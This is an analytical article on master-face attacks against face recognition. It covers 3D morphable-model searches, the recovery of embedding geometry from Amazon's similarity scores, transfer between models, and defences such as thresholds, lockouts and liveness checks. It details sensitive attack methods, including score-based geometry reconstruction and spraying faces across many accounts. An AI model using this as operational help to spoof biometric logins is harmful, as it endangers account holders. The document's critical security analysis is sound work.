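Building one starts with scans of many people. Software fits the same mesh of points to every scan, so that a given point is always, say, the tip of the nose. Averaging two scans then gives a plausible third face instead of a blur. A statistical method finds the main ways in which the faces differ from their average, and any new face is the average plus some amount of each. In the notation of Egger, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *3D Morphable Face Models*, a model with separate controls for identity and expression is

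$$c=\bar c+E^{s}w^{s}+E^{e}w^{e}$$

Here $\bar c$ holds the coordinates of the average face, the columns of $E^s$ and $E^e$ are typical differences in shape and expression, and the $w$'s set how much of each to add. Changing $w^e$ but not $w^s$ can make the same person smile. A similar formula describes skin colour. The original 1999 model used scans of 200 people.

Liang and colleagues used a later model called FLAME, described in *Learning a model of facial shape and expression from 4D scans* (Li, Bolkart and colleagues, 2017). FLAME has 5,023 points, learned its shapes from 3,800 head scans, and adds joints for the neck, jaw and eyeballs. Its user can therefore turn the head or open the mouth without changing the identity settings. StyleGAN doesn't separate these controls, so a step in its latent space may change pose, expression and identity together.

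### Searching for a match in both systems

The search used CMA-ES, with 22 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds. It varied only shape and skin colour, and kept a neutral expression and a frontal pose. For a candidate $x$ and a set $T$ of real scans, the main score was

$$\mathrm{FMR}_{\text{joint}}(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} m_{2D}(x,t)\,m_{3D}(x,t)$$

where each $m$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A scan counts only if both models match it. Liang and colleagues also penalised extreme shapes, since the search would otherwise accept anatomically implausible faces.

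They compared this score with average similarity, which Nguyen's group had used in 2020. After 1,000 rounds, counting joint matches produced a face that matched 6.6 percent of the scans used in the search, while average similarity produced one that matched 0.06 percent. A face can have a high average similarity in both systems and still get few joint matches if it resembles one group of people in colour and a different group in shape.

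For comparison, they rebuilt the StyleGAN method with a newer reconstruction network. The resulting face matched 2.87 percent of the same scans. It almost never passed both checks on new people, even with the models used in the search.

### Blending master faces and making them move

Each search took about 13 hours on one graphics processor. After producing three master faces, Liang and colleagues blended each pair in nine proportions, which gave 27 more faces in less than a minute. These blends combine faces that already match many strangers, unlike morphs of known people. A blend can match people whom neither source face matches, because its embedding may lie between theirs.

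The separate controls also allow reenactment, in which the attacker changes a finished face's expression or pose. This could matter for systems that ask users to smile or turn their heads. Liang and colleagues produced such variants and measured how often they still matched, but they did not test them on a working liveness check. They warn that success in a particular pose may be fairly low because 2D models are sensitive to pose. They also acknowledge that their method can't respond to instructions in real time.

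### Known, partly known and unknown targets

The searches used 1,500 scans of 60 people from the BU-3DFE collection, with FaceNet for colour and a converted photo model, IResNet100, for shape. Liang and colleagues then tested the faces on the other 40 people in BU-3DFE and on the Headspace and Texas 3D collections. They also swapped in two other models, AdaFace for colour and Led3D for shape.

The table shows six of their twelve settings. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of scans in the evaluation group that the master faces matched in both systems. The second is the same percentage for ordinary faces from the test collection. Liang and colleagues report the ordinary rate for one face, and the rates for three and thirty faces follow from it if matches are independent.

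| Models attacked | Test collection | One face | Three faces | Thirty faces, including blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the search | BU-3DFE | 4.2 / 0.35 | 14.0 / 1.0 | 19.2 / 10 |
| Same as in the search | Headspace | 0.6 / 0.31 | 1.2 / 0.9 | 4.2 / 9 |
| Same as in the search | Texas 3D | 0 / 0.01 | 0 / 0.03 | 0 / 0.3 |
| Both different | BU-3DFE | 3.8 / 4.5 | 6.8 / 13 | 20.6 / 75 |
| Both different | Headspace | 0 / 0.18 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 5 |
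| Both different | Texas 3D | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 4.4 | 0 / 36 |

The chance figures for thirty faces are probably too high, because ordinary faces tend to match the same few people. Ordinary faces from the test collection also share its scanner and processing, which may help them match. Even so, the master faces had a clear advantage only in the first row, where the attacker knew both models and had scans from the same collection. Against two unknown models and a new collection, thirty master faces matched one person in about 500 in Headspace and nobody in Texas 3D.

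Liang and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that their faces beat the average real face on Headspace even with unknown models, but this compares thirty master faces with one ordinary face.

The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because BU-3DFE has 25 scans of each person. If the researchers divided the 40 test people equally, each group had 20 people and 500 scans. The 4.2 percent for one face would then be 21 scans, which could all show the same person. In the other half of the test people, the thirty faces matched 4.4 percent of scans instead of 19.2 percent.

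When the recognition models were replaced one at a time, the master face's shape transferred to some extent but its colours did not. With FaceNet kept and only the shape model replaced, one master face matched 4.0 percent of the BU-3DFE evaluation scans, compared with 0.84 percent for an ordinary face. Using shape alone, Led3D matched it to 7.0 percent of the people in Headspace, about three times the ordinary rate, although the search had used neither that model nor those people. AdaFace, which compares colour images, matched it to nobody in Headspace. In Texas 3D, the shape did not transfer either.

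A real face sometimes did better than the generated ones. Liang and colleagues picked the real scan that matched the most others during the search stage. In the first setting, it matched no new people in both systems, but against the two different models, it matched 10.4 percent of the BU-3DFE evaluation scans, more than three generated master faces combined.

All of this was at loose thresholds. On BU-3DFE, three of the four models had equal error rates between 9 and 12 percent.

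Liang and colleagues offer no tested defence. They write that researchers can adapt existing detectors of fakes to 2D attacks, but that comparable work for 3D systems is missing. They list three limitations of their method: its skin textures are too coarse to convince a human viewer, it optimises only one face at a time, and it fails against unknown models when the target population differs from the one used in the search. Their results support this last limitation more than their conclusion that the attack could compromise systems whose models or users are unknown.

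### What remains untested on phones

Both studies computed depth images from digital faces and passed them directly to research models. Neither attacked a phone or put a physical face in front of a depth camera. Of the models tested, Led3D was the closest to consumer hardware, because its developers trained it partly on low-quality scans from Microsoft's Kinect sensor.

A phone may also use different information. Both 3D studies used ordinary colour images for the second check, while Apple describes a camera that projects thousands of infrared dots and records a depth map and an infrared image. To counter fakes, the camera randomises the order of these captures and projects a device-specific pattern. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, a random person has less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of unlocking someone else's device. The combined system in the 2022 study accepted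 strangers at about 4,000 times that rate. Nobody has shown how many people a 3D master face would match at Apple's threshold.

A master face could in principle be made into a solid object. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *UiAs* that custom 3D masks unlocked phones and tablets from four manufacturers in 37 to 83 percent of attempts, while flat fakes failed on all of them. Each mask cost about $2,000 and copied the face of the person enrolled on the device, so none was a master face.

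## Similarity scores from a commercial service revive the attack, 2026

On newer recognition models, master faces had clearly beaten chance only when the attacker could run the target's own model, which an outsider can rarely do. Paik and Hwang, with two colleagues at Hanyang University in Seoul, found a way around this requirement. Many companies rent face comparison from a provider such as Amazon or Tencent instead of running a model themselves, and the providers publicly name some of these customers. Anyone can rent the same service and compare any photos they choose.

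The group presented this work at the ACM CCS security conference in The Hague in November 2026. Using only the similarity scores that Amazon's service returns, they made master faces that matched more people on that service than ordinary photos did. They didn't need a photo of a victim or access to a company's systems. But the match rates are far below those of 2021. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five master faces matched 0.14 percent of the test photos from LFW, compared with 0.05 percent for five ordinary faces.

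### Choosing points before faces

Like the Ottawa team with its Einstein photos, Paik and Hwang look for the best points in the embedding space first and make faces for them afterwards. For an attacker with $Q$ tries, they want the $Q$ points whose caps together contain the most people:

$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_Q}\ \Pr\Bigl[\,t\in\bigcup_{i=1}^{Q}B(z_i,\tau)\Bigr]$$

Here $t$ is the embedding of a random person, and $B(z_i,\tau)$ is the cap of points within the match threshold $\tau$ of $z_i$. With one try, the best cap is the one most likely to contain $t$, which is also the cap that defines fuzzy min-entropy. Nobody has a formula for how real faces are distributed, so the researchers estimate the probability as the share of faces in a collection that fall within the caps, using one photo each of 93,431 people.

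This turns the attack into the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to choose, from many overlapping groups, the $Q$ that together have the most members. The problem is NP-hard, so finding the best choice is impractical for large collections. But the greedy method, which Shmelkin and colleagues had used on generated faces, always gets reasonably close.

To see why, suppose the best $Q$ groups together contain $M$ people, and the greedy method has covered $C$ people so far. The best groups must contain at least $M-C$ people it has missed, so at least one of those groups contains $(M-C)/Q$ of them or more. The greedy method picks a group at least that good, and each round therefore shrinks the shortfall $M-C$ to at most $1-1/Q$ of its previous size. After $Q$ rounds,

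$$C\ \ge\ \Bigl[1-\bigl(1-\tfrac1Q\bigr)^Q\Bigr]M\ \ge\ \Bigl(1-\tfrac1e\Bigr)M\approx 0.63\,M$$

With five tries the guarantee is 67 percent of the best possible coverage, and with thirty it is 64 percent.

Paik and Hwang first sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means, and the greedy method then chooses only among the cluster centres. It is guaranteed to cover at least 63 percent of what the best selection of those centres would cover, but points elsewhere on the sphere may be better. The guarantee also applies only to points and to the people in the search collection, so it sets no minimum for how many new people the finished images will match.

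### Recovering the geometry from scores

All this assumes the attacker knows everyone's embeddings. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its service computes an embedding for each face but never returns it. For each pair of faces, customers get only a score from 0 to 100, which Paik and Hwang convert into an approximate cosine similarity.

If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the hidden embeddings, their pairwise similarities form the matrix $S=A^{\mathsf T}A$, and any other square matrix $L$ with $L^{\mathsf T}L=S$ must equal $RA$, where $R$ is a rotation or a mirror image. The scores therefore fix where the faces lie relative to one another, much as a table of distances between cities is enough to draw a map but not to tell which way is north. Since $R$ doesn't change the distances between faces, the caps that contain the most people in the reconstructed embeddings contain the same people in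 the original ones.

The 2021 search could in principle have used similarity scores too, but it compared each of 26,400 generated faces with 4,038 people, more than 100 million comparisons in a single run. With a map of the embedding space, an attacker can search for points that match many people without querying the service about every candidate.

Paik and Hwang turn the chosen points into pictures using a network that reverses a different, freely available recognition model. The resulting images are 128 by 128 pixels, and a viewer can tell little from their appearance about whom they match.

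The same reasoning could apply to other biometrics. Some iris systems, for example, store a string of $d$ bits and count how many differ between two strings. If every 0 becomes $-1/\sqrt d$ and every 1 becomes $1/\sqrt d$, each string becomes a vector of length 1, and the number of differing bits is

$$\frac{d\,(1-\cos)}{2}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Two four-bit strings that differ in one bit have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the formula gives back 1. A table of bit differences therefore reveals the geometry as well as a table of similarities does. Paik and Hwang did not test the attack on irises or voices.

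### Five, ten and thirty tries

The researchers attacked Amazon's service and three open models: ElasticFace, a model trained with the ArcFace method, and AdaFace, which uses a newer type of network called a vision transformer. They used only similarity scores, even for the open models. The table gives the percentage of LFW test photos that matched at least one face in each set.

| False match rate | Tries | ElasticFace, ordinary faces | ElasticFace, master faces | Amazon, ordinary faces | Amazon, master faces |
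|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.52 | 2.74 | 0.49 | 1.37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.04 | 4.74 | 0.98 | 2.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 3.09 | 12.13 | 2.92 | 5.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.054 | 0.441 | 0.049 | 0.143 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.109 | 0.550 | 0.098 | 0.199 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.325 | 1.685 | 0.294 | 0.817 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.014 | 0.059 |
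| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.041 | 0.114 |

At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker trying five master faces on Amazon's service would match about one photo in 700, compared with one in 2,000 for five ordinary faces. Those five master faces did as well as about 15 ordinary faces would, and the five made for ElasticFace did as well as about 41. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, thirty master faces did as well as about 54 ordinary faces on Amazon's service and about 124 on ElasticFace.

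These faces are about as strong as those that earlier researchers made with full access to a modern model. On ElasticFace, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, Friedlander and colleagues' sets of nine faces matched 6 to 7 percent of the people used in the search. Ten of the new faces matched 4.7 percent of LFW photos, after a search on a different collection. The attack has not become much more powerful, but it now works for someone who has never had the model.

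Paik and Hwang think the master faces did worse on Amazon's service because the conversion from its scores to cosine similarities is inexact. That is plausible, but for Amazon they also skipped a final step that refines the images, and they recovered less of the geometry than they did for the open models. Amazon's model may also be harder to attack. AdaFace needed no conversion, yet with five tries at 1 in 10,000 its master faces matched only 3.8 times as many LFW photos as ordinary faces did, not far above Amazon's 2.9.

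### Six photos behind the factor of 9.5

In the abstract, Paik and Hwang report that their attack raises the success rate "by up to 9.5×". The figure comes from ElasticFace with five tries at 1 in 100,000, where master faces matched 0.076 percent of LFW photos and ordinary faces 0.008 percent. The smallest differences between the paper's results suggest that one photo is about 0.013 percent of this test set, which would mean that the master faces matched about six photos and the ordinary faces an average of about 0.6.

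With only six matches, the true factor could be from about 3.5 to 20, and some of the six photos may show the same person. With ten tries, the master faces matched about four photos, fewer than with five. An attacker with ten tries could reuse the five faces and add five more, so the drop must come from building each set separately and from the small number of matches. On CASIA-WebFace, a second test collection with one photo each of 10,572 people, the same five-try setting gave a factor of 4, also based on about four matched photos.

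The range that Paik and Hwang give for Amazon's service, 1.75 to 6.57 times the ordinary rate, has the same weakness. Both ends come from five tries at 1 in 100,000, one on CASIA-WebFace and the other on LFW, and each rests on about four matched photos at most.

The results at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 are much more reliable. With five tries on ElasticFace, master faces matched about 34 LFW photos, compared with 4 for ordinary faces, and about 47 CASIA-WebFace photos, compared with 6. The advantage was a factor of about 8 on both collections, while on Amazon's service it was 2.9 on both. Master faces did better than ordinary ones in all 72 combinations of model, collection, number of tries and false match rate, though the smallest advantage was only a factor of 1.6.

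Paik and Hwang tried several settings for their search and kept those with the best results. A real attacker could not tune the search on the target's users, so the published figures may be somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably modest, because the researchers used the same settings for all three open models and both test collections.

Some of the people in the test photos may also have been in the collection used for the search. Paik and Hwang searched on MS1MV3, which is closely related to MS1MV2, where Wu, Tian and colleagues found 2,009 of the people in LFW's test photos, or 47 percent. If all of them are also in MS1MV3, they make up only about 2 percent of the people in it, too few to have much influence on where the best points lie.

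### Thresholds below Amazon's default

For Amazon's service, the three false match rates in the tests correspond to scores of 22.9, 45.0 and 68.7, all below the service's default threshold. The service reports two faces as a match only if they score at least 80, unless the customer changes the threshold, according to AWS's developer reference page, *CompareFaces*. AWS gives 80 as an example for sorting personal photos and 95 for verifying identity. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence*, a later paper from the same Hanyang group, that the recommended score for law enforcement is 99.

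Paik and Hwang do not report how many people their master faces match at thresholds of 80 or 95. At 68.7, five faces matched three or four LFW photos and one or two from CASIA-WebFace. These collections are too small for a useful measurement at a stricter threshold.

AWS reports that an outside testing laboratory, iBeta, measured error rates at a threshold of 95 for six groups of people, divided by skin tone and sex. No group had more than about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons or more than about 0.03 percent of its genuine pairs rejected. The photos were sharp and well lit, so these figures are close to best-case. At these rates, five ordinary faces would match at most about 6 people in a million. If master faces still matched 2.9 times as many people as ordinary faces, as they did at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, they would match about 17 in a million. It is unknown whether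 they would keep this advantage, because an image must land closer to its target point to pass a stricter threshold.

Customers can still choose a lower score, and some probably do, to avoid refusing genuine users. The results for Amazon therefore apply best to customers who have lowered the default. AWS also advises customers to have a person review any result that affects someone's access to services.

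In all their tests, Paik and Hwang fed image files directly into the models or Amazon's service. They did not present a face to a camera or attack any company's working system. They leave printed images and 3D masks to future work.

### Faces made on a different model

Paik and Hwang also tested what an attacker could do without the target's scores. They made master faces using another ArcFace model that they could use freely, then tried them on the other three open models and on Amazon's service. The table shows the percentage of LFW photos the faces matched at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. "Tailored" faces were made with the target's own scores.

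| Target | Tries | Ordinary faces | Faces made on another model | Tailored faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.441 |
| ArcFace | 5 | 0.048 | 0.180 | 0.388 |
| AdaFace | 5 | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| Amazon | 5 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.143 |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.325 | 1.183 | 1.685 |
| ArcFace | 30 | 0.286 | 1.415 | 1.510 |
| AdaFace | 30 | 0.273 | 1.080 | 0.897 |
| Amazon | 30 | 0.294 | 0.468 | 0.817 |

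With thirty tries, faces made using another model matched roughly four to five times as many photos as chance on the open models, and 1.6 times as many on Amazon's service. With five tries on Amazon's service, they matched slightly fewer photos than ordinary faces did.

These transferred faces beat ordinary ones in 65 of the 72 combinations. All seven failures were on LFW with five or ten tries, and four of them were against Amazon. Paik and Hwang describe the transferred faces as falling between ordinary and tailored ones, which is true in 50 cases. The transferred faces beat the tailored ones in 15 cases. Many of those cases involve only a few photos, but with thirty tries on AdaFace, about 84 photos matched a transferred face and about 70 matched a tailored one.

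One possible reason is that the network that generates the faces reverses the attacker's own model, so it can turn a point found in that model's embedding space directly into a face. A point found in AdaFace's embedding space has to be translated between the two spaces first, which loses some accuracy.

The success of transferred faces is consistent with Terhörst and colleagues' 2022 result, because that study tested faces made with older models, while Paik and Hwang made theirs with a modern one. Good modern models place people in much the same positions relative to one another, as Rubab and colleagues also found, so a region that is crowded in one is likely to be crowded in another. The crowded regions of an older model probably result more from mistakes that newer models no longer make.

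Paik and Hwang also searched among more people, 93,431 compared with at most 5,749 for the Tel Aviv group. They aimed each image at a chosen point, while the Tel Aviv group picked the best of many StyleGAN portraits. Neither study varied these factors separately. A direct test would run the older StyleGAN search on one modern model and test the resulting faces on another.

Shared training photos explain less about transfer here than they did for Nguyen and colleagues' early faces, where they seemed to decide whether a face transferred. The attacker's model and ElasticFace were both trained on collections derived from MS-Celeb. Yet with thirty tries at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the transferred faces had a larger advantage on the ArcFace and AdaFace models, which were trained on a separate collection, WebFace, than on ElasticFace.

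### Adding noise to the scores

As a countermeasure, Paik and Hwang propose that providers add random noise to the scores they return. This would make the recovered map less accurate, and its fullest caps might no longer be the fullest in the real space. They suggest borrowing methods from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what someone can learn from a system's answers, but they did not test any of this.

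Their evidence that noise would help is the attack's weaker result on Amazon's service, which they attribute to errors in the converted scores. But the attack still worked despite those errors. In the five-try test at 1 in 10,000, master faces matched nearly three times as many photos as ordinary faces did. To stop the attack, noise would have to distort the scores more than the conversion does. It would also have to stay the same for any given pair of photos, because an attacker could average out fresh noise by repeating the request.

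Honest users would pay for the noise, though the paper gives no estimate of how much. Noise pushes some genuine pairs below the threshold and lifts some strangers above it. The strangers matter more than one might expect, because far more of them score just below the threshold than just above it. If the false match rate falls with the threshold $\tau$ as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies it by

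$$e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

On the ArcFace model in these tests, raising the cosine threshold from 0.241 to 0.301 cuts false matches tenfold, so $\lambda$ is about 38. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would then nearly double the false match rate, and the operator would have to raise the threshold by about 0.017 to undo that. On AgeDB-30, which pairs photos taken years apart, the higher threshold would reject about one more genuine pair in a hundred, not counting those the noise itself pushes below it. This is a rough estimate, and nobody has shown whether noise of that size would stop the attack.

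Providers could instead hide the scores and return only whether the faces match. Kim and colleagues call this the straightforward defence against a related attack, where the attacker sees scores against the victim's own enrolled face. They add that insiders, such as a customer's software developers, could still see the raw scores. Hiding the scores would also make it harder for honest customers to choose a threshold, which AWS tells them to do by testing different values on their own photos.

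Adding noise to the similarity scores or hiding them would not stop an attacker from using faces made on another model. On Amazon's service, these transferred faces had about a third of the advantage over chance that tailored faces had. This result is for the LFW dataset with thirty tries, at false match rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

Changing the recognition model might defend against both kinds of face. Kim and colleagues' related attack succeeded 41 percent of the time on a model trained to spread embeddings more evenly, compared with 85 and 89 percent on two similar models without that training. A more even spread should also leave fewer crowded regions for a master face to use. On another model, whose geometry is less like that of the open models, the attack succeeded only 0.13 percent of the time. An unusual geometry might stop transfer from the open models, but it would not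 by itself remove the crowded regions. Kim and colleagues did not test master faces on either model.

Amazon does not appear to have responded publicly to the master face results. In their ethics statement, Paik and Hwang do not say whether they informed the company. They released only part of their code, which they say is not enough to attack a real system.

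## What limits the attack in deployed systems

A threefold advantage like the one on Amazon's service helps an attacker more in some systems than in others, depending on how the system uses face matching. A phone compares a face with its owner's and asks for a passcode after a few failed attempts. An office gate may search a list of a thousand employees. A bank opening an account online compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Any of the three may also check that a live person is in front of the camera.

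### Thresholds and attempt limits for logins

The login volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies, requires a false match rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 for all demographic groups. NIST previously allowed 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. On Amazon's service, switching to the new limit removes about nine tenths of the matches that five master faces get under the old one.

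NIST also limits consecutive failed tries. After ten, the system must enforce a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further try, and after 100 it must turn off biometric login. These limits apply to systems with presentation attack detection, which tries to tell a live face from a print, a screen or a mask. NIST requires this detection for face recognition. For other biometric systems without it, the limits are five and 50.

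Phone makers use stricter false match rates. Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives a limit of 1 in 50,000, and the project's rules from the time of Android 9 required a wait of at least 30 seconds after five failed tries. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts Face ID's rate at less than 1 in a million, or as much as 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. After five failures the phone requires a passcode. The risk of a false match is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

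The last column below gives the chance that at least one of that many different strangers gets in.

| System | False match rate | Failed tries | Chance for that many strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, before the waits begin | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| NIST, before face login ends | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Android | 1 in 50,000 | 5 | 0.01% |
| Apple, two appearances | 1 in 500,000 | 5 | 0.001% |
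| Apple, one appearance | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.0005% |

At NIST's limit, ten master faces made for Amazon's service would open about one account in 500, compared with one in 1,000 for ten strangers' faces. Nobody has published results for a set of 100 master faces, or for any set at the phone makers' thresholds. The largest well-measured advantage on a modern model is about eightfold, for five faces on ElasticFace. Even if master faces kept that advantage on Apple's phones, five tries would open about one phone in 25,000, an estimate that ignores the depth camera.

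Not every stated rate has the same evidence behind it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login products, sets out its tests in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). At the lower levels a laboratory confirms a rate of only 1 in 100, using as few as 25 people, and the vendor supplies its own data for 1 in 10,000. Twenty-five people make only 300 pairs, far too few to check the stricter figure. The higher levels use at least 245 people, who make 29,890 pairs. (The document is inconsistent about which levels need a laboratory to confirm 1 in 10,000. Its table lists 1+ and 2+, while its text lists 2 and 2+.)

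### One face tried on many accounts

Attempt limits apply to each account separately, so an attacker who doesn't care which account they get into can try a few faces on each of thousands of accounts. Criminals do the same with common passwords, a technique called password spraying.

Master faces work particularly well when the attacker spreads the tries across many accounts. Let $c_1$ be the share of people matched by the best single face. Trying $Q$ different faces on one account succeeds with a probability of at most $Qc_1$, and usually much less, because the later faces match fewer people, some of whom the earlier faces already match. Trying the best face once on each of $Q$ accounts opens $Qc_1$ of them on average.

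In the 2021 results for FaceNet, nine faces tried on one account had a 44 percent chance of opening it. The best single face matched about 17 percent of people, so trying it once on each of nine accounts would open 1.5 accounts on average, with an 80 percent chance of opening at least one. Spreading tries across accounts gains almost nothing with ordinary strangers' faces, because each is about as likely to match as the next.

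With modern models, the attacker gains more from trying many accounts than from using master faces. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, trying the same five images on each of 10,000 accounts would open about 14 accounts with the Amazon master faces and about five with ordinary faces. Paik and Hwang put the one-time service fees for their attack at about $100. Based on their price list, nearly all of that pays for enrolling the 93,000 photos used in the search.

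Lockouts may not stop a patient attacker. NIST advises services to ignore earlier failed attempts once the account's owner logs in. This keeps a few bad photos from locking owners out, but it also gives the attacker a new set of tries.

The attack assumes that one server compares everyone's faces. If the comparison takes place on each user's phone, the attacker has to obtain every phone, and trying 10,000 accounts becomes impractical. NIST recommends comparing faces on the user's device because central systems have more potential for large-scale attacks. It also allows biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key. Master faces pose little risk to logins at a bank that follows both rules, but much more at one that accepts a selfie from any device with no second check.

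### Searching a list of enrolled people

At a gate that searches a list, the attacker needs to match anyone on it. Suppose a set of faces matches a share $p$ of the population. A randomly chosen person escapes all the faces with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independently chosen people all escape with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that the set matches at least one of them is therefore

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

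Paik and Hwang give this formula but don't apply it to particular lists. The table shows it applied to such lists, using their LFW results for five tries on Amazon's service.

| People on the list | Ordinary faces, 1 in 10,000 | Master faces, 1 in 10,000 | Ordinary faces, 1 in 100,000 | Master faces, 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 13% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
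| 1,000 | 39% | 76% | 7% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | 50% | 99% |

With 1,000 people enrolled and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five master faces would open the gate about 75 percent of the time. Five ordinary faces would open it 39 percent of the time, so that threshold is too loose for such a gate. At the stricter setting, the estimate for master faces is 37 percent, but it is very uncertain because it comes from three or four matched photos. The CASIA-WebFace result for the same setting gives 13 percent.

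The formula assumes that the people on the list resemble a random sample of the test collection. Employees of one company may be more alike than a random sample, in which case a set of faces could match many of them or none. Treating all sets of ordinary faces as equally good also overstates the baseline a little. If half of these sets matched 0.098 percent of people and the other half matched nobody, the average would still be 0.049 percent, but the chance of getting through the gate would be 31 percent instead of 39.

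Turning the formula around gives the largest list that keeps the attacker's chance below a chosen limit $\xi$:

$$N\le\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{1-\xi}$$

If the operator accepts a 1 percent chance that an attacker opens the gate within five tries, a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 can enroll about 20 people if the attacker uses ordinary faces, but only seven if the attacker uses master faces.

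Larger lists therefore need a far stricter threshold. For searches that agencies may run when registering people, the identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allows at most one false hit in 1,000 searches. The test list must be at least 90 percent as long as the real one. With 1,000 people enrolled, that limit requires a false match rate of about 1 in a million per comparison. The chance that at least one of five strangers gets through the gate would then be about 0.5 percent. For five master faces, it would be about 1.5 percent if they kept their threefold advantage, which nobody has measured at that threshold.

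Border systems with very long lists can use fingerprints as well as faces. The EU's Entry/Exit System limits false hits to 0.1 percent per search, both for fingerprints alone and for fingerprints combined with faces, according to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry Exit System*.

Gates have another weakness because a failed search isn't tied to any account. A login system can lock the account under attack, but when a gate finds no match, there is no account to lock. The system has to count failures at the gate instead, and on a busy morning some of those come from genuine employees.

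Requiring visitors to present a card first removes most of the problem, because the gate then compares the face with only one person's record. An attacker's chance of getting in with five master faces falls from 76 percent to 0.14 percent, even with a stolen card. Passport gates already have this advantage. Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* cover reading and verifying the passport's electronic data as well as comparing the face. The looser rate of 1 in 1,000 that Frontex recommends is therefore easier to defend at a border gate than at an office with a long list.

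### Remote identity checks

A person opening a bank account online typically photographs an identity document, or lets a phone read its chip, and then takes a selfie, and the system compares the two faces. For the higher of its two certification levels, the FIDO Alliance requires a false accept rate below 1 in 3,000 and a limit of five transactions, each of which may include several attempts. At a rate of 1 in 3,000, at least one of five strangers would be accepted about 0.17 percent of the time. NIST requires a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single comparison.

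A master face is of little use against a service that compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document, because the attacker normally supplies both pictures. Someone who can forge the document can print any face on it and then show the same face to the camera. Someone with a stolen document already has the victim's photo, and a fake built from that photo should match far more reliably than a master face. A master face might help against a service that compares the selfie with a photo in a government database and asks the applicant only for a name and number. Even then, the attacker may be able to use the name to find a photo of the victim online.

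Some providers also search their existing customers for duplicates. A master face might match several of them, which would make it easier to detect. NIST requires a manual review before a provider refuses anyone over a duplicate match, partly because twins can also match.

### Detecting a fake in front of the camera

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers testing and reporting for presentation attack detection. Its main measure for a whole system is the impostor attack presentation accept rate, the share of attacks using one kind of fake that the system accepts. To be accepted, a fake must pass the liveness check and match the enrolled person.

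Both NIST volumes limit the success rate of fakes to 7 percent, as a recommendation for logins and a requirement for remote identity checks. The FIDO Alliance has laboratories test 14 kinds of fake on 15 people. For remote identity checks, no kind may succeed more than 7 percent of the time, and the overall success rate must stay below 4 percent. For logins, the limit is 15 or 7 percent, depending on the certification level. Since 2023, the tests have included deepfake videos.

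The Android Open Source Project sorts phones into three classes and allows an overall spoof acceptance rate of up to 7 percent in the highest. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that some specialists think a system with strong security should allow closer to 1 percent. The measurements are also fairly coarse. With the sample size Android recommends, a result of 7 percent means the true rate is between 2 and 12 percent.

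A liveness check reduces the success of master faces more than that of ordinary impostors. A live stranger showing his own face passes the check, but a printed master face has to get past it as well as match someone. If the check accepts 7 percent of fakes, a master face must match about 14 times as many people as an ordinary face to succeed as often as a live stranger. Neither the faces made for Amazon's service nor those made for ElasticFace reached that ratio.

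Ten printed master faces on Amazon's service would then get in about once in 7,000 attacks, even if they matched as many people as the digital originals. One live stranger gets in about once in 10,000 attempts, and ten live accomplices about once in 1,000. So where the liveness check meets its limit for the type of fake used, an attacker is more likely to get in with ten accomplices than with ten printed master faces.

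The 7 percent applies only to the kinds of fake in the test. The custom 3D masks in the *UiAs* experiments often unlocked phones that flat fakes could not, so a master face made into such a mask would keep much more of its advantage. But each mask is expensive and shows only one face, which would still have to match the phone's owner by luck.

None of the official tests described here measures master faces directly. Android's protocol counts a fake as valid only if it would match the enrolled person with the liveness check switched off. A master face that matches one person in a thousand would almost always fail this condition. The protocol also excludes "patterns that act as main prints", apparently meaning master prints. The Android Open Source Project says nobody has shown that such patterns work against depth-based face recognition, but it considers it plausible that future research will,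 and promises to revise the tests if that happens.

### Detecting images fed in behind the camera

An injection attack feeds an image or video directly into the software as if the camera had just captured it. An attacker with master faces then loses no image quality to printing and can try thousands of accounts much more easily.

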